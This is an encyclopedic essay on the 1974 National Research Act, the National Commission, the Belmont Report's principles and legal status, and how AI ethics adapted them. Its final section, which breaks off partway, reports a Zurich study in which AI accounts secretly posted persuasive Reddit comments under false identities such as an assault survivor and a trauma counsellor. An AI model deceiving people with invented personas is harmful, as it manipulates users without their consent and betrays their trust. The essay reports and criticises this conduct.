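# The National Research Act of 1974, the National Commission and the Belmont Report, and their use as models for AI

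## How Congress created the National Commission, 1972 to 1974

President Richard Nixon signed the National Research Act into law on 12 July 1974. Title II of the Act set up a temporary body of eleven people under the name National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its main task was to work out the ethical principles that should underlie research on human beings. The Commission is best known for the Belmont Report, which it submitted in 1978 and the government published in 1979. The report rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken both the principles and the Commission as models.

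Under current US regulations, a human subject is a living person whom researchers study by doing something to them, dealing with them directly (in an interview, for example) or using their identifiable private information. The National Research Act of 1974 does not define the term. Informed consent is voluntary agreement to take part in a study by someone who has received and understood adequate information. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a hospital, university or other research institution that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. Such committees already existed when Congress put the name "Institutional Review Board" into law in 1974.

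### Doctors or the government

For a long time, research subjects depended on the investigator's conscience for protection. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners and set out ten principles, known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent. The World Medical Association issued its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and the American Medical Association published guidelines in 1966. None of these codes had a means of enforcement.

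Committee review developed separately, in the government's research hospital. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, opened a Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, and had investigators' colleagues review hazardous or unorthodox studies there. In 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, extended prior review to outside institutions that did research with Public Health Service money. A committee of the investigator's associates had to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, how the investigator obtained consent, and the balance of risk and benefit. By the end of that year the policy also covered behavioural and social science. Marian Ratnoff (1975), in *Who Shall Decide When Doctors Disagree*, traced this history and defended the resulting system, in which doctors reviewed other doctors.

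Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia research at Harvard, gave critics of that arrangement evidence but still sided with the profession. In 1966 he published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with 22 examples of studies that he judged unethical or questionably ethical. They came from mainstream medical journals, as the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) points out, so editors and reviewers had accepted them. Beecher charged that many of the patients had never had the risk properly explained to them, and that hundreds more had not known they were in an experiment. He did not ask the state to take over, however. Fully informed consent is very hard to obtain, and he thought a conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator was a more reliable safeguard.

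Ratnoff, a practising lawyer in Cleveland, made a fuller case from the same outlook. He argued that ethical judgement at the bedside needs flexibility, because a patient's illness may suddenly call for an experimental departure from accepted practice, and a statute cannot foresee when this will happen. He thought laymen would add little to doctors' moral insight, since Beecher and a few colleagues had identified the abuses themselves. Ratnoff argued that they had done so to make physicians more alert and did not want a bureaucracy to grow out of their work.

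In the late 1960s, Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether the government needed a formal way to deal with new biological technologies. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the Stanford biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress that moralizers would use an ethics commission to obstruct medicine, according to *What's the Use*, a comparison of federal bioethics commissions. The House never responded to Mondale's efforts.

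### The exposures of 1972

Publicity changed the politics. In *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, an essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the philosopher and physician Carl Elliott dates the Act's origins to January 1972, when a young doctor, Mike Wilkins, appeared in an ABC news report on the Willowbrook State School in Staten Island, New York. Conditions there were horrific, and researchers had deliberately given hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. Readers of medical journals already knew about Willowbrook, since it was among Beecher's 22 examples. The parents had consented, but the Institute of Medicine considers that consent suspect because parents had reason to fear that the school would not admit their children if they refused.

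Soon afterwards Martha Stephens, who taught English at the University of Cincinnati, called reporters together to tell them about experiments at her own university. Researchers there, funded by the Pentagon, had exposed vulnerable cancer patients to whole-body radiation to learn how much a soldier could withstand in a nuclear attack.

The Tuskegee story broke in July, when the Associated Press reported on documents from a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun. Since 1932 the Public Health Service had been following poor Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The researchers told the men that they had "bad blood" and let them believe that their injections were treatment. They attracted and kept participants with free meals, car trips and help with burial costs. When penicillin became the standard cure, the study's sponsors told the men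 not to seek it. Ratnoff adds that later investigators found no written protocol and doubted whether the study was statistically sound.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on health, was already holding hearings on medical abuses. In November 1972 he called for a federal policy on human experimentation, and in February and March 1973 he began hearings on the Tuskegee study. Two men from the study came from Alabama to testify. Ratnoff read the transcript and thought the men were only dimly aware of how much the researchers had deceived them. They asked for compensation to look after their health.

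The executive branch had meanwhile started its own inquiry. On 24 August 1972 Merlin DuVal, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (the parent department of the Public Health Service), announced a panel under Broadus Butler, the president of Dillard University. The panel delivered its final report on 28 April 1973, according to the entry *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel* in the archival database SNAC. DuVal had asked it to judge both the Alabama study and the department's general protections for research subjects. The panel's answer to the second question is the one relevant to the Act.

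Katz, Brown and colleagues wrote that answer for the panel in *Report on Charge III*. They wanted to keep prior review by committee but found the committees badly equipped. The department's standards were vague. Committees did not publish their decisions, so no one could learn from them. Researchers often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance", follow-up after approval was haphazard, and the department had no effective procedure for dealing with institutions that ignored its policy. The rules were also fragmented, with one policy for outside research that the department funded, another for research by Public Health Service staff, and separate regulations for drug trials. None of them covered research at the Department of Defense.

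They proposed a permanent National Human Investigation Board with authority to regulate at least all federally supported research on human subjects. They wanted it outside the department because they did not believe an agency that conducted and funded so much research could police it dispassionately. The board would write detailed rules, hear appeals when investigators and committees disagreed, and publish important decisions so that standards could develop case by case, as in the common law. It would also set up no-fault insurance for people injured by research.

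Ratnoff thought this was a blueprint for rigidity and complained that the panel had ignored two decades of progress at NIH. His complaint has some force against the idea that doctors had done nothing, but it is a weaker argument against outside control, because the Public Health Service was still running the Tuskegee study in 1972, six years after the Surgeon General had told universities to set up review committees. Katz and colleagues also relied in part on the sociologist Bernard Barber, whose interviews with researchers suggested that a "significant minority" might not live up to high ethical standards. Ratnoff had a stronger reply here, that many of Barber's conclusions came from interviews at two institutions, out of some 1,600 that received Public Health Service grants.

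### Humphrey's board and Kennedy's commission

Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota proposed something close to what the panel wanted. His National Human Experimentation Board would have been a central body of experts, appointed by the president, with authority to regulate and review all federally funded medical research. Elliott places the bill after the Tuskegee hearings, but the idea was older, since the *Congressional Record* for 15 September 1972 lists S. 3951, a National Human Experimentation Standards Boards Act. Elliott writes that Humphrey's bill failed because the medical establishment vigorously opposed any regulation.

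Kennedy then turned to a more modest plan, a national commission. Ratnoff describes a Senate bill, S. 2072, that would have let the commission set the rules for ethical research, review board procedures and compensation rates for injured subjects. Under the final Act, the Commission could only make recommendations. Congress joined the provisions on the Commission to H.R. 7724, a House bill on fellowships and training for medical researchers, which became Title I. Ratnoff resented the link between training money and ethics rules. The link may also have made the rules easier to pass, since research institutions badly wanted the money.

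The House passed its version in May 1973 by 354 votes to 9, and the Senate passed its own that September by 81 to 6. A conference committee reconciled the two. The Senate accepted the result on 27 June 1974 by 72 votes to 14, as Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 865* records, and the House followed the next day by 311 to 10. Nixon signed the Act two weeks later, during the Watergate scandal and less than a month before he resigned. Elliott found no record of what Nixon thought of it.

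Elliott calls the outcome a "watered-down political compromise", and a comparison with the Tuskegee panel's proposal bears him out.

| | Tuskegee panel's board, 1973 | National Research Act, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent | 24 months to do its work, then dissolution |
| Power | To regulate research | To advise the Secretary and Congress |
| Position | Independent of the department | Members appointed by the department's Secretary |
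| Reach of committee review | At least all federally supported research | Institutions seeking money under the Public Health Service Act |
| Injured subjects | No-fault insurance | No provision |

Elliott still considers the Act a significant improvement on what came before. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* points out that Congress could have left the matter to the department, which already had its panel's report, but chose to have a wider range of questions examined in public. The objection to this more favorable reading is that Congress left the final decision to the department whose conduct had caused the scandal. How much the Commission could achieve therefore depended on the terms that bound the Secretary.

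### What Title II required

Congress gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare 60 days to appoint the eleven members, from fields that included medicine, law, ethics, theology, the sciences and public affairs. Exactly five had to be current or former biomedical or behavioural researchers who had worked with human subjects, so researchers could not form a majority. Ratnoff thought this showed a "generalized distrust of the scientist". The members elected Kenneth Ryan, chief of staff at the Boston Hospital for Women, as their chairman. The other members included lawyers, a professor of Christian ethics, a professor of bioethics and the president of a national Black women's organization.

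The central duty, in section 202, had three parts: to identify the basic ethical principles that should underlie research on human subjects, to develop guidelines that would put them into effect, and to recommend administrative action to the Secretary. On the way, the Commission had to consider at least five matters:

- the boundary between research and the routine practice of medicine
- the role of risks and benefits in deciding whether research is appropriate
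- guidelines for selecting subjects
- the nature of informed consent in different research settings
- ways of monitoring IRBs and enforcing their decisions

Summaries of the Act often give only four and leave out the review boards.

Congress also required the Commission to study consent by children, prisoners and "the institutionalized mentally infirm", the use of brain surgery to change behaviour, and the need to protect subjects in research that the Secretary did not regulate. The Commission could hold hearings and obtain information from any federal agency. Later accounts sometimes describe it as a regulator, but the Act did not let it issue a regulation, approve or stop a study, or punish anyone. Congress also provided for a standing advisory body, the National Advisory Council, to take over from July 1976. The Secretary would chair the Council, and no more than three of its seven to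 fifteen other members could be researchers.

The binding rule on review boards came from a different part of the Act, Section 212, which directed the Secretary to require, by regulation, that any institution applying for a research grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act show that it had established an IRB to protect the rights of subjects. A company that paid for its own experiments could avoid this requirement. The rule was not very new to universities, because Congress was largely writing into law a system that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare already ran. Six weeks before Nixon signed the Act, the department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) had made committee approval a condition of departmental funding for research that put subjects at risk. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* amendments of March 1975 report that the congressional conference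 committee "expressed satisfaction" with those rules.

Section 213 barred the Secretary from conducting or supporting research on a living human fetus, before or after an induced abortion, until the Commission made its recommendations on fetal research. The only exception was research done to help that fetus survive. Ratnoff warned that the ban would halt work with fetal tissue on polio, measles and cancer. But it covered only living fetuses, and only research that the department carried out or funded.

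The Commission's leverage came mainly from section 205, which required the Secretary to respond to its recommendations. He had to publish each one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 60 days of receiving it, and invite comments. He then had 180 days from publication to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate for protecting subjects in research under his programmes. If he thought it was, he had to act as quickly as was feasible. If not, he had to publish that decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons". Ratnoff thought this requirement was very easy to meet, since the Secretary had "merely to publish" his reasons, and argued that nothing assured researchers that the Secretary's moral judgement would be better than their own.

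### How the duty worked: fetal research

The report on fetal research was the first real test of section 205, because Congress had set a special deadline of about four months for it. The Commission submitted its recommendations on 21 May 1975, which ended the statutory ban. The Secretary published them in the Federal Register on 8 August, 19 days past the 60-day limit, but did not use the further 180 days that the Act gave him for a decision. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* rules appeared in the same issue, took effect at once, and lifted a separate moratorium that the department had imposed in August 1974.

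Most of the recommendations became regulation. The department had planned "consent committees" to oversee the recruitment of subjects, but dropped the plan because the Commission preferred to leave that job to the IRBs until the Commission had finished studying them. The Commission also wanted a national body to consider hard cases, and the department decided to set up two Ethical Advisory Boards. On research involving the fetus in the womb, the department thought it reasonable to accept the Commission's findings as "the best possible judgment on the matter", reasoning that the Commission had already weighed all the arguments the public had sent in.

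The Secretary departed from the Commission's recommendations on two points of substance. First, the Commission would have allowed research in several situations if the mother consented and the father did not object. The department required the father's consent, with exceptions for cases such as research on the mother's own health needs or a father no one could reasonably find. It argued that the best way to establish that a father does not object is to ask for his consent. Second, the Commission wanted to prohibit any procedure that would change how long a nonviable fetus lived outside the womb. The Secretary made an exception for research into new ways of bringing such fetuses to viability, because earlier research of this kind had helped doctors save smaller and smaller infants.

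The Commission therefore made recommendations, which the Secretary turned into binding rules, changing them where he disagreed. Elliott is right that the Commission's power was purely advisory, but its advice was unusually effective, at least when it asked for something definite and the department was already writing rules on the subject. The fetal report met both conditions, but later reports may not all have done so.

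Later reports covered prisoners in 1976, children and psychosurgery in 1977, and IRBs and people in mental institutions in 1978. Several matched parts of the regulations the department had planned. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, a historical study, describes the plan as a basic policy followed by separate subparts for fetuses and pregnant women, prisoners, children and the mentally infirm. The study also finds provisional principles in the Commission's early work on fetal research: avoid or minimize harm, treat people fairly, and respect subjects by requiring their informed consent. The Commission returned to general principles in *The Belmont Report*, which, unlike most of its other reports, makes no specific recommendations for administrative action.

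## What the Belmont Report says and what legal force it has

The report takes its name from the Belmont Conference Center, a Smithsonian Institution property in Elkridge, Maryland, where the commissioners spent four days in February 1976 discussing basic principles. They also discussed them at monthly meetings over nearly four years. They submitted the text on 30 September 1978, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published it in the Federal Register on 18 April 1979. The department's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the official version online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

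### The drafting

In 2004 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rules on human subjects, interviewed people who had worked on the report. One was Tom Beauchamp, a Georgetown philosopher who joined the staff after the retreat to write the report. In his interview, published by OHRP as *Tom Beauchamp*, he says the commissioners had considered as many as seven principles and cut the list to three, but had settled little at the retreat beyond the three headings. When he asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, what the three meant, Yesley replied that he was not sure, that he doubted the Commission was sure either, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out.

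The commissioners found Beauchamp's draft too philosophical. They wanted IRB members to be able to read it, so he took out Kant, Mill and much else. He estimates that the commissioners' discussions of the report take up less than 100 pages of the session transcripts. Everyone expected the Commission's other volumes to matter more, because the Secretary had to respond to them. Beauchamp thought he had been given the least desirable work because he was the newest member of staff.

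Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who taught medical ethics in San Francisco, also thought of the report as secondary. In OHRP's *Albert Jonsen* he describes it as a short preface that would give readers some general ideas before they reached the regulations. He and Beauchamp remember the final edit differently. Jonsen recalls working at his typewriter at home with several colleagues around him, while Beauchamp recalls a meeting room at NIH. They may be describing separate sessions. Jonsen also insists that the commissioners wrote the Commission's reports themselves, but Beauchamp says there were staff drafts that were cut many times before any commissioner saw them. Beauchamp gives the more detailed account of how the Belmont Report was written, and he credits Robert Levine with the opening part on research and practice.

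### Research and practice

That opening part concerns which activities need review. The Commission defined practice as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol. The distinction depends on purpose rather than novelty, so a surgeon who tries an untested technique on one patient is not doing research for that reason alone. The Commission still wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage, and it said that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

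This line leaves some risky medicine outside the system. Beauchamp and Saghai, who examined the Commission's deliberations, conclude that the commissioners also leaned towards stronger oversight of practice but did not propose regulations for it, largely for political reasons. Jonsen told OHRP that the definition depends heavily on whether someone can design a protocol. Doctors try many new things where that seems impossible, for example because a disease is lethal and they will not deny a possible treatment to a control group.

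Footnote 3 narrows the report's scope further. The Commission wrote there that the problems of "social experimentation" may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, so it "specifically declines to make any policy determination regarding such research at this time". It left the subject to a successor body. The Commission did not define social experimentation, which ordinarily means trying out a policy or programme on a population, such as a change in welfare payments, to see what happens.

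The footnote does not exempt social science as a whole, since behavioural research was part of the Commission's charge. Jonsen thinks the principles apply to every kind of research on people. Beauchamp agrees that they were meant to, but told OHRP that the Commission paid "very, very little attention" to social and behavioural studies. Anyone who extends the report to experiments on whole populations is taking up a problem that the Commission deliberately postponed.

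### Respect for persons and informed consent

The first principle combines two moral requirements. Researchers must acknowledge the autonomy of people who can deliberate about their goals and act on what they decide, and they must protect people whose autonomy is diminished by immaturity, illness, mental disability or severe restrictions on their liberty. How much protection someone needs depends on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. Others should periodically reassess whether the person lacks autonomy.

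The Commission used the example of prisoners to show that these requirements can conflict. Respect seems to require that prisoners have the same chance to volunteer as anyone else. But prison conditions may subtly coerce them into studies that they would refuse if they were free, in which case respect requires protecting them. The Commission called this a dilemma and did not resolve it in the Belmont Report. Jonsen adds, from the Commission's work on prisons, that much of the pressure came from other inmates, who handed out favours to friends and punished enemies. Research had become part of this system, so a rule against coercion by guards would not have addressed this pressure.

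Beauchamp thought the principle was badly constructed. He believed that protecting people from harm belongs under beneficence, and that the Commission had combined the two into a "mishmash". He argued for separating them, but Ryan, the chairman, did not want to reopen the matter. The objection is convincing for infants or comatose patients, who have no considered choice for anyone to respect. It is weaker for prisoners, who can make such a choice and need protection from pressures that distort it.

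In practice, respect for persons means informed consent, which the Commission divided into three elements.

*Information* covers the procedures, their purposes, the risks and expected benefits, any alternative treatments, and the subject's right to ask questions and withdraw. Deciding how much to tell subjects is harder. The Commission rejected the customary medical standard of telling people what practitioners usually disclose, because research takes place where no common understanding yet exists. It also doubted the malpractice-law standard of telling people what a reasonable person would want to know before accepting care, because a volunteer takes on risks that no treatment requires. It tentatively suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, under which people would get enough information to decide whether they want to help advance knowledge, given that the procedure is unnecessary for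 their care and perhaps not fully understood.

Under *comprehension*, the Belmont Report makes the investigator responsible for checking that the subject has understood, if necessary with an oral or written test. People with limited understanding should still choose as far as they can, and researchers should honour their objections unless the study offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. A third party who gives permission for them should be able to watch the research and withdraw them from it.

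*Voluntariness* requires freedom from coercion and undue influence. Coercion is an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward or some other overture. An ordinary inducement can become undue if the subject is especially vulnerable. The Commission admitted that no one can say precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

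Some studies would fail if the subjects knew everything about them. A psychologist who measures whether people help a stranger cannot announce this beforehand. The Commission allowed incomplete disclosure only if it is clear that:

1. it is truly necessary to accomplish the goals of the research
2. the subjects face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal
3. there is an adequate plan for debriefing subjects, when appropriate, and for giving them the results

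Even then, researchers may never withhold information about risks to win cooperation, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. The Commission also warned against confusing disclosure that would invalidate a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator.

### Beneficence and the assessment of risks and benefits

The Commission treated beneficence as an obligation, though the word often means kindness that goes beyond duty. It gave two rules: do not harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. These rules conflict in research. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that no one should injure one person, whatever the benefit to others, but researchers can learn what is harmful only by exposing someone to a risk of harm.

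The Belmont Report applies the principle of beneficence through a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. The word "risk" already implies a probability and "benefit" does not, so the Commission asked reviewers to compare the probabilities and magnitudes of possible harms with those of the anticipated benefits. People may call a remote chance of paralysis a "small risk" because it is unlikely, and a near-certain bruise a "small risk" because the harm is minor. Harms may be psychological, legal, social or economic as well as physical. Reviewers should first check whether the study's assumptions are valid, then set out the nature, probability and size of each risk, and then test the investigator's estimates against known facts or other studies.

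Benefits to society can justify risks to subjects if the subjects' rights are protected, but the risks and benefits to the subjects themselves normally carry special weight. The Commission set one absolute limit, that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified. It also told reviewers to ask whether a study needs human subjects, to be "extraordinarily insistent" on the justification when there is a significant risk of serious impairment, and to demand a reason for involving vulnerable people. These rules guide the comparison of risks and benefits but don't specify how much benefit to others justifies a given harm to a subject. Beauchamp said in 2004 that people understand risks and benefits fairly well but still do not know how to balance them.

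### Justice and the selection of subjects

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The Commission listed five accepted ways of distributing burdens and benefits, but did not choose among them: by equal share, need, effort, contribution to society or merit. It argued from historical examples, citing the men in the Tuskegee study and the poor ward patients of the nineteenth century, who served as subjects while private patients received most of the improvements in care.

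The Belmont Report applies the principle of justice to the selection of subjects at two levels. Individual justice requires researchers to choose fairly among individual subjects, without reserving promising treatments for favoured patients or selecting "undesirable" ones for risky studies. Social justice concerns whole classes of people. Researchers should select adults before children, and less burdened groups should be the first to accept risks in research that offers no therapy, unless the study concerns a condition specific to the burdened group. The second level is necessary because fair individual choices can still produce an unfair pattern. If a hospital serves only poor patients, its researchers may select among them impartially, but the poor will still bear all the risk.

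The Commission also wrote that therapies developed with public money should not benefit only people who can afford them. But the report's section on applications deals with entry into studies and offers no way to secure access to the resulting therapies. Jonsen acknowledged to OHRP that the Commission had defined both justice and beneficence quite narrowly, and had concentrated on the selection of subjects because it had seen abuse there.

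### Agreement on cases, agreement on principles

Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with the Commission, later argued that the commissioners had agreed more readily about particular cases than about the principles meant to justify their conclusions. They developed the point in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a defence of moral reasoning from cases. If they are right, the principles summarize judgements that the commissioners reached by considering cases, and people who receive only the principles lack most of the reasoning behind those judgements.

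Jonsen's interview gives an example from the Commission's report on children. The Commission nearly reached a dead end over research that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, but might stop something as terrible as polio. Its principles appeared to rule such research out. The commissioners decided that no one could settle the matter before an actual situation arose, with its own urgency and probabilities of harm and benefit. Jonsen compares the principles to the Bill of Rights, which does not rank its guarantees and leaves courts to resolve conflicts case by case.

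Beauchamp told OHRP that there was "complete agreement" on the three categories, which survived every later discussion. But Yesley's answer to him suggests that the commissioners agreed on the three terms while disagreeing about what they meant. Beauchamp also kept checking the new text against the Commission's earlier reports to make sure that it did not contradict them, so the conclusions about fetuses, prisoners and children limited what the principles could mean. But the Commission had already used provisional ideas of harm, fairness and consent in its 1975 report on fetal research. General ideas seem to have guided the commissioners from the start, and the cases made those ideas more specific.

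Both men agree that the report gives no principle automatic priority. But Beauchamp observed that in practice respect for persons comes first, because a study cannot proceed without adequate consent from the subject or a third party, and that justice is "a distant third".

Later critics have focused on what the three principles leave out. In 2006, Nancy Shore reported on her interviews with researchers who run studies jointly with the communities they study. These researchers found the principles too uniform and wanted ethical analysis to consider culture, gender, ethnicity and place. Jonsen partly agrees. He thinks respect for persons can cover people as members of communities, but he fears that too strong an appeal to the community's good would revive the "crude social utilitarianism" that the Commission set out to reject. Neither he nor Beauchamp defends the report's omission of conflicts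 of interest. Jonsen would keep the text and add "frontiers" sections on such questions.

### From statement of principles to regulation

The Belmont Report is not a law or a regulation, and the federal rules predate it. The Commission noted in the report's first footnote that the department's 1971 guidelines became part of federal regulations in 1974. In their accompanying letter, the commissioners asked the department to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy, so that officials, IRB members and investigators would have "common points of reference". The department published the report in the Federal Register and invited comments on that request, but publication did not make the principles binding.

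The principles reached investigators through regulations that HHS wrote separately, and investigators are legally bound by those regulations rather than by the report. In 1981 the department issued revised regulations that drew on the Commission's more specific recommendations. Under the current version, an IRB must find that a study minimizes risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that investigators will obtain informed consent unless an exception applies. These requirements clearly correspond to the Belmont principles, although Beauchamp did not know who in the department was responsible for this.

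In 1991, 14 other departments and agencies adopted rules identical to subpart A, the basic part of the HHS regulations (Federal Register, 2011). This shared policy, called the Common Rule, sets requirements for the membership, procedures and records of IRBs, and obliges federally funded investigators to obtain and document consent in most cases. The Common Rule does not include the other HHS subparts, which give extra protections to groups such as prisoners and children.

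The agencies revised the Common Rule in January 2017, and institutions had to comply with most of the new version from January 2019. The revised rule names the Belmont Report in two operative provisions. An agency head's judgement about whether an activity falls under the rule must be consistent with the report's ethical principles, and so must the alternative procedures when an agency head waives requirements for some research. The report has some legal force, but only through these references, which constrain the officials who apply the rule. Investigators' duties still come from the rule's detailed provisions.

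### Federal oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Common Rule remains in force, but OHRP, the office that oversees it, has shrunk. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that in spring 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the committee that advised the HHS Secretary on human research protections, and that OHRP fell to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. HHS dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, effective 18 July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had just arranged funding for a study of provisions in the revised rule that she did not consider "evidence-based", including the requirement that consent forms present "key information".

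An HHS spokeswoman, quoted by Puresource News, said that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable". The office was still working in early 2026, when it announced changes to the system through which institutions formally commit to the rules. But Public Citizen points out that OHRP could inspect few IRBs even before the cuts, and it is unlikely to inspect more with a quarter of the staff.

HHS also said, in a statement of its regulatory priorities, that it was considering revisions to "modernize and simplify" the Common Rule itself. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the revisions at the proposed-rule stage. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that the plan would widen exemptions for some low-risk studies, make small changes to approved protocols easier and clarify the meaning of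 "undue influence". HHS argues that this would let reviewers concentrate on riskier research, but concedes that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes unevenly.

Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, treats the plan as an attack on protections for vulnerable people, meant to benefit private industry. The passages she quotes from the official agenda show a wish to reduce administrative burdens, but they do not establish an intent to benefit industry or give the new definition. The current rule refers to Belmont twice, but those references govern decisions made under the rule and would not prevent HHS from rewriting the rule itself. When Blizovsky wrote in October 2026, HHS had not published the full wording of the new exemptions, so it was impossible to tell which studies would no longer require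 review.

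## How AI ethics borrowed the Belmont principles

The Belmont principles reached AI ethics by two routes. Some researchers took them directly from the report and applied them to people whom computing research might harm. Others started from the four principles of biomedical ethics, which Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress wrote for medicine as a whole. Writers on AI often treat the two lists as one, although Belmont is about how researchers treat their subjects, and most AI ethics principles are about how finished systems affect everyone.

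### Computing research with no visible subjects

Security researchers ran into the limits of the Belmont framework early. Suppose a scientist studies a botnet, a network of hijacked home computers that criminals control. She works only with machines, but a mistake could disrupt the computers of hundreds of thousands of people whom she cannot identify, let alone ask for consent. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, extended the Belmont principles to such cases. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, found that the computer scientists, lawyers and government funders who developed the report drew on past controversies in their field, much as the National Commission had reasoned from cases.

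The group kept all three principles but said researchers should first ask whether a study could harm anyone, rather than whether it involves human subjects. Researchers should therefore begin by listing everyone with a stake in the work, including computer users, network owners, the police, and criminals who might exploit the published results. If they cannot practicably obtain consent, they can ask an IRB to waive it, and the IRB may require them to notify people afterwards.

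The Menlo Report also adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. It requires researchers to check which laws apply, to be open about their methods and results, and to answer for their actions. The report describes this principle as already implicit in Belmont's principle of beneficence, but lists it separately because one internet study can fall under the laws of several countries, and those laws may conflict.

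The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that no one could enforce the new principles and urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead. The principles did come with no recommended means of enforcement. But privacy law does not specify how much risk a botnet researcher may impose on strangers, so the principles were useful even without legal force.

AI researchers often study people directly, for example by having them talk to chatbots or play games with artificial agents. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% had collected new data from people. Of those papers, 26% reported independent ethical review, 18% reported consent and 25% reported payment. Reports of review were much more common in the NeurIPS papers (54%) than in the AAAI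 papers (10%). These figures measure only what researchers reported, and some may have obtained consent without mentioning it.

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, proposed the principles of autonomy, beneficence, justice and accountability. He took the first three from Belmont and its successors and added accountability because companies dominate AI research. A company's interests in a study may conflict with the participants' interests, and the company has far more money and legal expertise. Some companies ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and the legal language may frighten them out of reporting harm even if the small print allows it.

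McKee also discussed crowdworkers, whom AI developers pay online to label data. Some review disturbing material, and others help train models that may replace them. The Association for Computational Linguistics lists crowdworkers separately from human subjects, but McKee saw a strong argument for treating them as participants, since they would then gain protection and oversight.

### Consent and fairness in training data

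In February 2024 Kristen Greene and four colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published *Avoiding Past Mistakes in Unethical Human Subjects Research*. They applied Belmont to people whose data researchers use to train AI. NIST's summary of the paper takes the principles in turn:

1. *Informed consent.* Researchers should tell people what will happen to them and their data, and ask them to agree. Developers who scrape the web usually cannot show that the people behind the data agreed to this use.
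2. *Risk assessment.* Researchers should design the study to minimize the risks to those people.
3. *Fair selection.* Researchers should check who is missing from the data as well as who is in it. Face recognition systems trained mainly on one demographic group are less accurate for others.

The third step shifts Belmont's emphasis from groups that researchers exploit to groups that they leave out.

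The proposal also goes further than US law. The Common Rule does not bind a company that pays for its own research. Even in federally funded work, much of what people post openly online falls outside the rule because it is not private. Greene told NIST that her team was not advocating more regulation. She said private companies could choose whether to adopt ethical review, which leaves the decision with the developers who would have to give up data.

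The first and third steps can also conflict. Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, argued that consent rules can bias the data used to train medical software. If some groups agree less often than others, the software learns less about them and may serve them worse. Consent also protects people less than it seems to, because a model trained on similar patients can reveal facts about someone who refused. Evans preferred an older approach that places strong duties of care on whoever holds the data.

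She also showed that the demand for consent to data use is newer than it seems. The National Commission found in 1978 that researchers who worked only from existing records did not normally ask for consent. The expectation of consent spread later, as bioethicists put autonomy above the other principles. Her argument is strongest in medicine, where patients as a group benefit from better software, and weaker for a commercial chatbot trained on forum posts, because the people who wrote the posts may get nothing in return.

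### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell the users about the experiment.

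Some accounts also used false identities. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator complains that accounts claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. Another account posed as a trauma counsellor.

A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a *Washington Post* reporter, that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which included the chatbot experiment and three other studies. The moderators said the researchers later changed their approach without consulting the committee, a claim repeated by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a partisan American site.

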